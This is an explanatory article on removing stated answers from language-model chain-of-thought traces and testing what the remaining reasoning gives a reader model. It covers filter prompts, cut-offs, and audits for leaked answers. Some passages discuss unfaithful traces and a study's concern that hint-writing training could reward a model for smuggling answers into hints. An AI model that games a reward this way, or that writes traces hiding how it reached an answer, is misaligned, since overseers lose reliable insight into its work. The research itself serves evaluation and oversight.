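# Removing the answer from a model's chain of thought and testing what the remaining text contributes

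## Why researchers remove the answer from an explanation

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. An ordinary language model starts its reply immediately, while a reasoning model has been trained further to write out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until somebody grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and explained away the clues that did not fit. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues and settled on the coffee bean. Writing the extra text uses more computing power per question, but it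 has brought large gains in mathematics, logic and science.

Training gives only weak grounds for reading a model's chain of thought the way a teacher reads a pupil's working. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the best-known published training recipes reward a model mainly for a correct final answer. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, scored the answer and the format of the output but did not directly score the content of the steps. A model can therefore earn its reward with steps that help it reach the answer but that no teacher would accept as a solution.

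The *trace* is the chain-of-thought text that a model writes before its final answer, and the *writer* is the model that produced it. A *reader* is a model or person that receives the question and a trace and must give the answer. In some experiments, the writer is also the reader and receives its own trace.

People have practical reasons to care what a reader can learn from a trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, give two: cheap, weak models can supervise strong ones only if they can follow the strong models' steps, and developers train small models on the traces of large ones. Investigators also use traces as evidence of what a system was doing. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2026 inquiry in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew on the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. Outside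 researchers often cannot get raw traces. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the companies supply only summaries of those models' traces. This is one reason most of the evidence on traces comes from open models.

### An example

Take a question simple enough to do in one's head. A clinic sees 12 patients an hour for 6 hours, and 8 leave untreated. How many patients did the clinic treat? A writer produces this trace:

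1. 12 × 6 = 72.
2. 8 left, so take 72 − 8.
3. That gives 64.
4. Check: 64 + 8 = 72.
5. The answer is 64.

Suppose a small model gets a question wrong on its own and right once it has the trace. Over a few hundred questions of this kind, its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, rises sharply. The writer could have explained the problems well, but a trace that consisted of step 5 alone might have raised accuracy just as much. Roytburg and colleagues give the example of a trace that reads "the answer is 5", which is short and free of repetition, but which most people would hesitate to call reasoning.

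### Four routes to the correct answer

A reader gives the same output, "64", whether it copied the number, followed the steps, took a hint about the method, or solved the problem without help from the trace.

*Copying* is the best documented of these routes, at least in small models. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three models on grade-school arithmetic. Each had 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by present standards. Liu took traces from problems that each model had already solved, put them back into the model's context and made it answer immediately. In one condition, Liu left the intermediate steps correct but replaced the final answer, wherever it occurred, with a wrong number. In the clinic example, this would mean keeping 12 × 6 = 72 and 72 − 8 but changing every 64 to, say, 57. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 8%. The Qwen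 and Llama models gave the planted number more than 90% of the time, and the Gemma model gave it 57% of the time.

The wording around a wrong number strongly affects how often models copy it. When Liu added one at the end of the trace in a phrase such as "the answer is", Qwen and Llama copied it in almost nine cases out of ten. A bare number in the same place misled them in 45% and 26% of cases. So these readers most readily copy the sentence that a filter would most obviously delete. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly rejected a planted number, so the figures for the smallest models do not carry over directly to larger ones. Copying does not disappear with size, though. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a study of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, also found that a reader's output tends to follow the stated answer rather than a conclusion worked out from the steps. Its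 main claims cover traces that end with a line like "The answer is X", as the clinic trace does.

*Following the reasoning* means using the intermediate results. Liu tested this too, by cutting each trace off before the answer first appeared. The Qwen model then solved 40% of the problems, compared with 11% with no trace. The figures were 18% and 2% for Llama, and 6% and 1% for Gemma. The remaining steps clearly helped, but it is uncertain how much, because roughly three-quarters of the problems recovered this way were a single arithmetic operation away from the last visible number. In the clinic trace, for example, the writer has done the multiplication and set up the subtraction by the end of step 2, so the reader only has to compute 72 − 8.

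*Taking a hint about the method* leaves more work to the reader. The reader might need only the idea of working out how many patients came and then subtracting those who left, and do all the arithmetic itself. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, tried to tell such hints apart from worked steps. They gave weaker models the openings of stronger models' reasoning traces on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and let the weaker models continue reasoning. They then examined 494 openings that did not yet contain the correct answer but enabled a weaker model to solve a problem it had otherwise failed. The useful content was a general approach in 235 openings, such as a way of splitting the problem into cases, and concrete progress in 234, such as an equation or a partial result. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned the labels,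 and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked by hand, so the even split is approximate.

A hint can help even if it isn't a coherent sentence. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave readers multiple-choice questions with intact or shuffled traces. In one set-up, accuracy was 49.9% without a trace and 84.2% with the full one. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only slightly, to 83.5%. Shuffling all the words lowered it to 69.6%, which still preserved more than half of the gain, though nobody could follow an argument in that condition. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic brought almost no benefit, so subject vocabulary alone does not explain the effect. Wang and Wei conclude that the gain comes mainly from the trace's words and from short runs of words that occur together.

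Their shuffled traces kept every word, including those in the answer sentence, so the 69.6% alone cannot rule out copying. A separate control is evidence against copying as the main explanation. When they deleted the sentences that declared the answer and left the rest in order, accuracy barely changed, and the only statistically detectable loss across three question sets was about half a percentage point. This differs greatly from Liu's result, but the two studies used different models and tasks (multiple-choice questions in one, arithmetic with very small models in the other), so we should not expect a single figure for how much readers copy.

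*Solving the problem unaided* is the easiest route to overlook. The reader in Wang and Wei's set-up was right half of the time when given only the question. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that leans on subject knowledge. Their readers differed in accuracy before seeing any of the trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same through much of it. A score with the full trace therefore includes the questions that the reader would have got right without it.

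### The basic test

To address this, researchers block some of the routes and measure how the score changes. They have a second language model, the *filter*, delete the *answer content*, which is any text that states the trace's own answer or something equivalent to it. The remaining text is the *filtered trace*. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took this precaution in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* when they tested whether one model's trace leads other models to the same answer. Researchers then compare the reader's accuracy in three conditions.

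| Condition | What the reader gets besides the question | Routes open to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Nothing | Solving unaided |
| Filtered trace | Steps 1 and 2 | Solving unaided, following the steps, taking a hint about the method |
| Full trace | Steps 1 to 5 | The same, and copying |

If the reader does clearly better with the filtered trace than with no trace, something in the text other than the stated answer helped it. The comparison does not show whether that was worked steps or a hint about the method. If accuracy drops back to the level without a trace, the stated answer may have been the only part that helped this reader, or the filter may have worked poorly.

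A filter can remove too little or too much. If it deletes only step 5 of the clinic trace, the reader can still copy the number 64 from steps 3 and 4. This is *leakage*, and it makes the remaining reasoning look more useful than it is. Deleting step 2 as well would be *over-deletion*, because it removes the instruction to subtract, which is reasoning and doesn't state an answer. Over-deletion usually makes the reasoning look less useful than it is. Both errors can occur in the same trace, and you can't tell from the resulting score.

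Liu's models failed almost completely when a wrong number stood in place of the answer, yet they solved some of the same problems from the same steps once the number was removed. A model may therefore copy an answer when one is present and calculate only when it is missing. So even with a perfect filter, success with a filtered trace shows what the remaining text can contribute when there is no answer to copy, but not whether the model used that text when the answer was there.

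### Useful, correct and faithful

The three conditions measure whether a trace is useful to a reader, not whether it is correct or reflects how the writer reached its answer.

A useful trace can be incorrect. Suppose the clinic also has 8 consulting rooms, and the writer subtracts the number of rooms from 72 instead of the number of patients who left. The arithmetic is correct and a reader that follows it will still reach the right answer, 64, but the derivation makes no sense. Such errors are hard to count in ordinary prose, so Puduppully and colleagues used artificial word problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 from 2019, on correct traces only. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in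 training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity.

In another experiment, the researchers scrambled a tenth of the words and symbols in the training traces. The resulting models were as accurate as those trained on clean traces, scoring 83.9% on one set of harder problems compared with 83.3% for the clean-trace models, but none of their traces passed the check. These results show that a model can produce a right answer from a broken derivation without any incentive to deceive. The experiments tested how useful a trace is to the model that writes it, in a synthetic setting, and do not measure how often large commercial models produce right answers this way.

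An accurate model can also write reasoning that is less useful to others. Roytburg and colleagues took problems that twelve models had all answered correctly and measured how well weaker models did when given portions of the twelve models' traces. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the twelve overall, ranked eleventh. A strong model can skip steps that a weaker model needs.

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects how the writer got to its answer, and a useful or correct trace may still be unfaithful. Suppose the writer had met the clinic problem in training and had 64 available before it wrote step 1. The five steps would read the same and would still be correct and help a reader, but they would not be the source of the writer's answer. An invalid trace also doesn't show that the writer failed to reason. Puduppully and colleagues stress that a model may have done useful reasoning internally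 even when its text does not hold together. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the writer, for instance by altering its trace midway and seeing whether its answer changes. A second model's score on a filtered trace doesn't test faithfulness, because it is evidence about the text and the second model.

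## Deciding what counts as the answer and writing the filter

Anyone who writes a filter must first decide which words in a trace count as the answer. A trace can reveal the answer in several ways, sometimes without stating it explicitly.

| Kind of answer content | Example |
|---|---|
| Declared answer | "The answer is 64." |
| Paraphrase or equivalent expression | "The clinic treated sixty-four people"; "72 − 8" |
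| Intermediate result equal to the answer | "That gives 64", before the writer has announced a conclusion |
| Closing check | "64 + 8 = 72, which matches the number who came" |
| Elimination of every other option | "It can't be A, B or D", in a question with four options |
| One field of a multi-part answer | "It treated 64", when the question also asks what share of patients left |

An answer is easiest to find when it follows a phrase such as "the answer is", but a reasoning trace can state its answer without one. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) includes a prompt for a teacher model that rewrites a weaker model's reasoning. The teacher must state its conclusion as a natural factual statement and must not write "the answer is". A trace in that style might end "The clinic treated 64 patients", and a filter that searches for announcement phrases would miss the answer.

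Elimination is hard to catch for a different reason, which is that no single sentence reveals the answer. "A is too small", "B ignores the people who left" and "D is more than the number who came" are each ordinary reasoning, but a reader who sees all three knows to pick C. A filter that checks one sentence at a time will keep all of them. Researchers have to decide in advance whether to keep eliminations as reasoning or delete the last one so that two options remain.

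When an answer has several parts, the remaining text may give away only some of them. A reader that copies "it treated 64" still has to find the share who left, so a grader that accepts only complete responses gives no credit for the copied half alone. But the reader has less left to work out. The simplest rule is to treat every field as a separate answer.

### Where reasoning turns into the answer

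In the clinic trace, step 1 (12 × 6 = 72) is reasoning. Step 3 ("That gives 64") is an intermediate result equal to the answer, step 4 (64 + 8 = 72) is a closing check, and step 5 declares the answer. Step 2 ("8 left, so take 72 − 8") could count as either the answer or reasoning, because 72 − 8 is another way to write 64, but this is also the only place where the writer explains what to do with the 8 people who left.

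Researchers can't decide what to remove just by checking whether an expression equals the answer. Both 72 − 8 and 12 × 6 − 8 equal 64, and every number in the second expression comes from the question. A filter that removed everything from which the answer follows would also have to remove step 1 and, strictly speaking, the question itself. The expressions differ only in how much work they leave to the reader, so researchers need to set a cut-off based on that amount.

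A narrow cut-off removes only text that presents something as the answer, which in the clinic trace is step 5. A middle cut-off removes every finished value of the answer, so it deletes steps 3, 4 and 5 and leaves steps 1 and 2. Calling the deletion of step 2 "over-deletion" assumes this middle cut-off. A broad cut-off also removes any expression that the reader could turn into the answer with a single operation, leaving only step 1.

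The choice between middle and broad can matter a great deal, since most of the problems that Liu's small models recovered from a cut-off trace needed only one more operation. Researchers can run both versions and report both scores. If the reader does well with step 2 and badly without it, the trace helped mostly by setting up the final calculation.

Factual questions need a different rule, because there is no calculation to finish. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, wanted to know whether the facts a model recalls in its trace help it find the answer. They had a language model list those facts, then removed only the ones that explicitly link the answer to the question. They thought removing every mention of the answer would be "overly aggressive", since a model may bring up a name during recall without settling on it.

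Suppose the question is which city hosted the 1936 Summer Olympics. Under this rule, the filter keeps "Berlin and Barcelona both bid for the Games" and removes "the Games took place in Berlin". A reader given the remaining sentence can narrow the answer to two cities. That may be acceptable in a test of recall, because the researchers want to study the related facts. But the rule is weak for measuring what a trace contributes once the answer is removed.

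### How much a disguised answer helps

The cut-off matters mainly if expressions like 72 − 8 influence readers. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that they do, although they put their hints after the question and not in a trace. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash up to 100 mathematics problems from each of AIME, GSM-Hard (difficult grade-school problems) and MATH-500. A line below the problem attributed the "definitive answer" to the user's professor. The answer appeared as a plain number or as an unevaluated expression with two or four operators. With two operators, 64 might appear as 9 × 8 − 8.

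| Model and problem set | No hint | Plain number | Two operators | Four operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 18% | 48% | 26% | 24% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, AIME | 68% | 94% | 75% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, GSM-Hard | 68% | 74% | 70% | 71% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, GSM-Hard | 68% | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 79% | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| Gemini 2 Flash, MATH-500 | 92% | 97% | 96% | 93% |

Marioriyad and colleagues describe accuracy with expressions as comparable to or slightly lower than accuracy with plain numbers. That description fits GSM-Hard and MATH-500 better than AIME, where the expressions produced only about a quarter of the gain. The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little. The percentages also cover only responses in the required format, which excludes more than a quarter of Gemini's AIME responses.

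The result is clearer for wrong hints on GSM-Hard, where a wrong answer disguised as an expression misled both models more than a plain wrong number did. GPT-4o scored 73% with the plain number, no worse than with no hint, but 52% with a two-operator expression and 40% with a four-operator one. Gemini fell to 45% with the plain number and to about 30% with either expression. This may be because a model has to write out an expression to evaluate it, and so includes it in its own working. Gemini referred to the hint in 11% of its responses when the hint was a correct plain number, and in about 90% when it was a correct expression.

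The evidence applies only partly to filtering, because every one of these expressions was labeled as the definitive answer, and 72 − 8 has no such label in the clinic trace. The filter should at least treat "the answer is 72 − 8" as a declaration, even if its cut-off keeps "take 72 − 8".

### A wrong answer has to go too

The filter has to remove the answer that the trace gives, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the writer of the clinic trace makes a mistake and ends with "The answer is 57". A filter that searches only for the correct value, 64, will leave 57 in the trace. A reader that copies 57 will then get the question wrong, and the researcher may conclude that the reasoning was unhelpful when the reader never used it.

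A plausible trace with a wrong conclusion can strongly influence a model's choice. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a driving model that writes a trace before it chooses a direction. They kept the model's description of the scene and randomly reversed only the direction words. The model's F1 score, a measure of how well its choices match the correct ones, fell from 72% to 17%. Driving decisions are very different from arithmetic, but the intervention is similar to leaving 57 in an otherwise sound clinic trace.

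The problem is just as serious when researchers measure agreement between readers instead of accuracy. Pal and colleagues measured agreement, and some of what they found was on wrong answers. If a filter had left a wrong answer such as 57 in the trace, several readers could have copied it and appeared to follow the same argument to the same mistake.

Gekhman and colleagues' filter removed both the correct answer and the answer the model gave. Removing the correct answer suits their purpose, because a trace may mention it and then reject it. In other experiments this is a drawback, because the filter cuts extra text only from traces that end in a wrong answer.

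### A prompt that deletes answer sentences

Pal and colleagues publish the full prompt for their filter, which they ran on o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It is a *blind filter*, meaning that it receives only the trace, without the question or the answer. The prompt first tells the model to keep the hints and remove the "answer sentences". It then defines a hint sentence as one that helps a person work on the problem without solving it, and an answer sentence as one that gives the "final answer, solution, result, or conclusion" outright.

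Five instructions come next, followed by the trace. The model must keep every hint sentence exactly as written, remove all answer sentences and statements, and preserve the wording, order and formatting of what remains. It must not add, rephrase or generate any text, and it must output only the hints.

Most of this wording is meant to stop the filter from rewriting the text, a real risk because the model could easily write a better explanation of its own. The definitions are less precise. "Result" could cover the 72 in step 1, which is the result of a multiplication, although "final" probably rules that out. There is also no rule for a sentence that contains both a hint and the answer. If the writer had combined steps 2 and 3 as "8 left, so 72 − 8 = 64", the filter would have to keep the sentence word for word as a hint and also delete it as an answer.

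### A prompt that masks the answer

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, took the opposite approach on 158 short Chinese reasoning questions. They used GPT-4o as an *answer-aware filter*, meaning a filter that is given the answer to remove. GPT-4o receives the question, the reasoning and the standard answer. It then replaces the answer, and anything in the reasoning with the same meaning, with the placeholder [MASK] instead of deleting sentences.

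Most of the prompt defines "the same meaning", which includes the number in another language or in words (4, four, 四), the number with a unit, phrases such as "the answer is" or an equals sign followed by the answer, and decimal, fractional and ordinal forms. If the correct response is that the question can't be answered from the information given, the filter must also mask statements that say so. It must replace each match with exactly one placeholder, though a sentence may contain several, and leave the order, line breaks and remaining text unchanged.

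The one exception is that the filter does not mask the answer's value where the reasoning is only restating the problem. If 60 patients leave in the clinic example, the answer becomes 72 − 60 = 12, which is also the number of patients who arrive each hour. A filter that masked every 12 would remove the arrival rate from the first step, 12 × 6 = 72, even though that step doesn't contain the answer.

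This prompt targets the standard answer rather than the one in the trace. Wu and colleagues produced the reasoning by giving five models the correct answer along with the question, so the two usually match. But the models still gave a different answer on 6% to 15% of the questions. Where the reasoning ended in such a wrong answer, the mask would have missed it.

They also tested an answer-removed version of each trace, which omits any sentence or clause that states the final answer or "unmistakably reveals" it. Their appendix gives the full masking prompt but no prompt or procedure for this version, so it is unclear whether a model or a person made the cuts, or how they judged what revealed the answer. The omission matters because readers scored about 11 percentage points lower with the removed version than with the masked one. The masked traces may still have revealed the answer, or the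 cuts may also have removed reasoning.

### The two prompts on the clinic trace

The following table shows both prompts applied by hand to the clinic trace, to illustrate what their wording implies. No model produced these outputs.

| Step | Deleting answer sentences (blind) | Masking the answer (answer-aware) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 6 = 72. | Keep | Keep |
| 8 left, so take 72 − 8. | Keep | Keep, or "8 left, so take MASK" on a strict reading |
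| That gives 64. | Probably delete, as a final result | "That gives MASK." |
| Check: 64 + 8 = 72. | Unclear | "Check: MASK + 8 = 72." |
| The answer is 64. | Delete | "The answer is MASK." |

The check in step 4 causes trouble under both prompts. Its purpose is to verify a result rather than state one, so a filter that applies Pal and colleagues' definitions literally could keep it, and the reader would see 64. Masking hides the number but leaves "MASK + 8 = 72", an equation with one unknown. Solving that is no easier than doing the subtraction in step 2 of the clinic problem. But when a value takes two pages to find and one line to confirm, the masked check could be much easier to solve than the original question, so it's safer to delete closing checks entirely.

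Step 2 shows how much a single phrase in a prompt can change what the filter counts as the answer. Wu and colleagues ask for everything semantically equivalent to the answer, which includes 72 − 8. But their examples are all finished values, so another run or another model might leave the expression in place. It would help to include an unevaluated expression among the prompt's examples and specify how to treat it.

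### Blind or answer-aware

A blind filter removes whatever conclusion the writer reached, right or wrong, and nobody has to extract the answer first. It also has less information to use if it starts solving the problem instead of editing the text. But it must infer which value is the answer. The last line of the clinic trace makes that easy. If the writer had run out of space after "That gives 64", a blind filter couldn't determine whether 64 was the answer or an intermediate step. Without the question, it also can't identify a restatement.

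Giving the filter the answer makes it easier to find early appearances and paraphrases of that answer, and to check that they are gone. Researchers should use the answer that the writer gave after its trace. The filter also needs the question, for cases like the 60 departing patients. But a model that has the question, the answer and a draft explanation can write a new explanation, and anything it adds will count as the writer's work.

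In multiple-choice questions, an answer-aware filter can reveal the answer through what it deletes. Suppose a trace discusses options A, B, C and D in turn and settles on C. If the filter deletes every sentence about C, the reader sees a discussion of only A, B and D and can infer the answer from the gap. The filter can avoid this by removing only the text that commits to C and keeping the neutral discussion of it. Gekhman and colleagues draw the same distinction for names.

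An answer-aware filter, which is given the question and the writer's own answer, is probably the better choice for most experiments, provided it can only delete text. A blind filter is a reasonable fallback when no final answer is available.

### Deletion, masking and padding

Deleting whole sentences is simple and leaves readable text, but it also removes reasoning whenever a step and its result share a sentence. For example, deleting all of "8 left, so 72 − 8 = 64" removes the subtraction, while deleting only "= 64" keeps it. Deleting only part of a sentence is therefore more precise, but more likely to garble the text.

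Masking preserves the sentence around the answer, but it also shows the reader where the answer was, what unit followed it and which equations it satisfied. Replacing each occurrence with a single placeholder, however long the answer is, at least hides the number of digits.

Padding replaces text with meaningless filler of the same length. Lin and colleagues did this to an entire trace to remove its content while preserving the structure of the sequence. Length can matter because a model performs computation for every token, the small unit of text it processes, and some of that computation may be useful whatever the words are. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces on factual questions with "Let me think.", repeated to the original length. On one question set, accuracy was 26% with the filler and 21% with reasoning switched off. On another, it was 55% with the filler and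 46% with reasoning switched off.

Part of such a gain could come just from switching reasoning on, so they also tested a single copy of the phrase. The repeated version did consistently better, which suggests that length has an effect. On the first question set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Deletion changes both the content and the length of the trace, but padding has effects of its own. Removing a few sentences from a trace of several thousand words probably changes the length too little to matter. The change could matter more in a short trace like the clinic example, where the middle cut-off removes three of the five steps. Padding only the answer would reveal its length, so researchers who pad should replace whole sentences. Deletion is the better default because its output is easy for a person to read and for a program to check.

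### String matching or a model

Using a program to find and delete every "64" takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses "sixty-four" and "8 squared" and also deletes a harmless mention of room 64. A language model can handle all of these cases, but it may respond differently on another run or rewrite text it should have left alone.

*RECAST* (2026), which describes a system for reconstructing reasoning traces, uses both a model and rules. The model first cleans each trace, with instructions not to add mathematical content. The rules then remove any remaining explicit answer declarations and check that some text is left. This order works well because simple rules are good at catching obvious lines that a model has missed. However, the model is allowed to rewrite text it classifies as noise, so a program can't verify the output by comparing it with the original.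 An experiment on what the writer's own words contribute shouldn't allow that rewriting.

*APR* (2026) prompts a model with the final answer and a trace to copy exactly the first sentence in which the trace arrives at that answer, or to return NULL if there is none. It does this to find redundant text after the point where the problem is solved. A filter could similarly use the model only to identify the sentences to remove and leave the removal to an ordinary program, so that the model cannot rewrite any of the text.

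Conclusions are concentrated at the end of a reasoning trace, but a model that checks only the end may miss some. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 traces of more than 300 steps from each of two training collections, counting each block between blank lines as a step. Three language models labelled the function of the first 12 steps, 12 random steps from the middle and the last 12, and a label counted if at least two models agreed. Conclusions made up 30% of the last 12 steps in one collection and 28% in the other, compared with 0% to 2% of the first and middle steps sampled.

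So conclusions cluster at the end, but a typical ending has three or four of them rather than one. Deductions were just as common there, at 31% and 29%, so cutting off the last dozen steps would also remove reasoning. A filter has to check the whole trace, because the middle can also contain the answer. At a rate of 2%, a stretch of 100 middle steps would contain about two conclusions, and another 7% to 9% of middle steps were verification, which can repeat a candidate answer. The labels also describe what a step does, not whether the answer appears in it, so "That gives 64" could well count as a deduction.

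### An algorithm for the filter

The procedure below uses an answer-aware filter that may only delete.

1. Save the original trace and never overwrite it. Record the writer's own final answer and list its obvious variants, such as 64, 64.0 and sixty-four.
2. Split the trace into numbered units. Use sentences, and split a sentence further where it joins a step to its result.
3. Give the filter the question, the writer's answer, the numbered units and the chosen cut-off, with examples on both sides of the line. Ask it to return the units that should remain, unchanged and in order.
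4. Check that the output is a subsequence of the input, meaning that deleting units from the original, without adding or reordering anything, would produce it.
5. If the check fails, run the filter again and tell it what went wrong. After a fixed number of failures, have a person edit the trace, and report how often this happened.
6. Search the remaining text for the listed variants. Send every match back for review unless it restates the question.
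7. Store the filtered trace next to the original, with each deleted unit and the kind of answer content it contained.

Several of these habits come from *RECAST*, whose pipeline keeps the raw trace, records the categories of removed text and feeds specific violations back to the model on a retry. It also runs the cleaning model at temperature zero, which makes the output less variable. Researchers should also record the exact model version, as Pal and colleagues did for o4-mini.

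Splitting a long trace at blank lines in step 2 avoids the trouble that sentence-splitting programs often have with formulas and decimal points. Hwang and colleagues tested this method and found a change of topic or function across 28% to 34% of blank lines, but within only 1% to 2.5% of the blocks between them. The blocks are coherent, but one block can easily hold both the last calculation and its result, so blocks are useful for locating answer content but too coarse for deleting it.

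The subsequence check in step 4 takes a few lines of code:

```
position = 0
for unit in output:
    while position < length(trace) and trace[position] != unit:
        position = position + 1
    if position == length(trace):
        reject
    position = position + 1
accept
```

The program goes through the original once, looking for each returned unit after the place where it found the previous one. Because it compares whole units, it rejects altered sentences that a check on single words would accept. A single-word check would accept "72 − 8 = 64", which appears nowhere in the clinic trace, because "72 − 8" is in step 2, an equals sign follows in step 4 and 64 in step 5. It would also let a filter turn "this is not 57" into "this is 57" by dropping one word.

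For a masking filter, the program must instead confirm that the text between the placeholders matches the original exactly and that each placeholder covers only a short span. Neither check shows whether the filter removed the right text. For example, an unchanged trace and an empty one both pass the subsequence check.

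## Checking what the filter missed and what it wrongly deleted

Researchers audit a filter by taking a sample of traces, marking the sentences that contain answer content, and comparing their marks with what the filter deleted. The audit gives two error rates. The *leakage rate* is the share of sentences with answer content that the filter left in, and the *over-deletion rate* is the share of all other sentences that it deleted.

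People can read only a sample of the traces by hand, so researchers also use automatic checks for leaked answers. Much of the evidence on these checks comes from research on model-written hints, which, like filtered traces, must not give away the answer to a question.

A check's *precision* is the share of its alarms that are real leaks, and its *recall* is the share of real leaks that set off an alarm. Recall matters more in an audit because a person can dismiss a false alarm after a minute of reading, but a leak that no check catches reaches the reader.

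| Check | Good at finding | Tends to miss | Tends to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| String or number matching | The answer in its expected form | Paraphrases, other word forms, eliminations | The same number or word used for something else |
| Language-model judge | Paraphrases and equivalent values | Anything its prompt tells it to ignore | Clues from which the judge can work out the answer |
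| Recovery probe | Patterns that point to the answer without naming it | Leaks too subtle for the probe | Answers that the probe calculates from legitimate steps |

### Searching for the answer as text

The simplest check is a program that searches the filtered trace for the answer. Cheng and colleagues used one for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They counted only standalone numbers, so a search for 64 would not match 640. As in filtering, such a search can mistake a harmless number for the answer. For example, if the answer is 2, it will match a number in almost any algebraic working. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues avoided exact matching for this reason when they audited hints for mathematics problems in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026).

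*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025) measured how much such a search misses. In the study, 41 adults took a science quiz with 30 short-answer questions. On 20 of the questions, they could ask for up to four hints written by a language model. After each question, they saw the correct answer and reported whether each hint had given it away, which produced ratings for 1,149 hints.

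Compared with these reports, exact matching had a precision of 83% and a recall of 7.5%. When the program found the answer in a hint, participants usually agreed that the hint gave it away, but the program found only about one in thirteen of the giveaways they reported. Searching for word stems would fix some of the misses, such as the program's failure to match "capillary" with "capillaries" or "volcano" with "volcanic". It wouldn't catch hints that describe the answer without naming it. For example, one question asked which atom the Bohr model works for, and a hint described hydrogen as the first element on the periodic table.

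Exact matching probably works better on arithmetic, because a number can be written in fewer ways than a scientific term. But the filter has already removed the most obvious statements of the answer before the audit starts, so the remaining leaks are more likely to be ones a search misses. The filtering procedure in the previous section also ends with a search for listed variants, so repeating that search in the audit would find nothing new. Finding no leaks through string matching is therefore weak evidence that a filtered trace has none.

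### Asking a language model whether the answer is there

A *judge* is a language model that reads a text and decides whether it contains the answer, including in paraphrase.

Labiad and colleagues used a judge because their training method could have encouraged leaks. They had a model with 7 billion parameters write as many as ten hints for a hard mathematics problem. A model with 32 billion parameters then made 128 attempts at the problem, divided among the hints. Training rewarded the small model when its hints led to correct answers, so it could have learned to solve the problem and put the answer in a hint. This was a realistic worry, because an identical small model trained to answer directly solved 16% of the test problems on a single attempt, though the larger model had earlier failed each of them 128 times in a row.

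Their judge received the correct answer and one hint, without the problem. They prompted it to act as a strict grader, told it not to solve the problem, and asked for a one-word verdict. It must answer "yes" if the hint states the correct answer or a mathematically equivalent value or expression, and "no" if the hint only describes methods, reformulations or a partial set-up. This rule resembles the middle cut-off for answer content, though the word "expression" leaves it unclear whether a hint containing 72 − 8 counts as stating the answer.

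The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. With the trained hints, the larger model solved 39% of 1,000 test problems at least once, up from 19%. If the judge was right, leaked answers could account for at most 3 of those 20 percentage points.

That conclusion depends on the judge's recall, and Labiad and colleagues don't report checking the judge's labels against human ones. If the judge caught only one affected problem in five, the true share would be 15%, enough to account for most of the gain. The pattern of correct answers is some evidence against this. Each hint went to 12 or 13 of the 128 attempts, so if a hint stated the answer and the larger model copied it, about a dozen attempts should have been correct. Half the attempts would then almost always have been enough to solve the problem. But the share of problems solved rose from 30%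 with 64 attempts to 39% with 128, so many problems had only one or a few correct attempts, which copying wouldn't normally produce.

Judges can have poor recall. Jangra and Muresan also tried one, and it caught only 18% of the giveaways their participants reported, though this was more than exact matching caught. Its precision was 27%, so about three-quarters of the hints it flagged were ones that participants found acceptable. For example, one question asked for the most abundant metal in the Earth's crust, and a hint mentioned the main component of bauxite, a common ore. The judge counted this as a leak of "aluminium", but the participant did not.

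These figures partly reflect a disagreement about what a leak is. The bauxite hint gives away the answer to people who know what bauxite contains but is of little help to others. The participants also gave their ratings after seeing the correct answer, which can make a clue look more obvious. In experiments with filtered traces, the reader is usually a language model, which can probably infer the answer from the hint, so the judge's verdict may be a better guide than the participant's. Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge uses their definition of a leak, though the low scores don't show that every judge fails.

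Cheng and colleagues wrote a narrower definition and checked the result by hand. String matching can't handle MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions or ZebraLogic's puzzles, in which the solver works out which person, pet or phone belongs in which house, so they used DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash as a judge for both. They gave the judge the correct answer and a trace split into ten segments. It had to name the earliest segment that states the complete correct answer, or return null if none does, and give a short reason for each segment.

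Most of the prompt limits what may count:

- The answer must appear in one continuous statement, so the judge may not combine facts from separate steps.
- Hints and partial narrowing do not count.
- If a segment boundary cuts a statement in two, the judge assigns it to the later segment, where the statement becomes complete.
- The judge may not solve the problem or infer an answer that the text leaves unstated.

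For ZebraLogic, whose answers have several parts, a second prompt tracks the individual fields of the solution. It counts a field only the first time the text gives the house, the attribute and the value together. The researchers can then see how much of the solution a reader already has.

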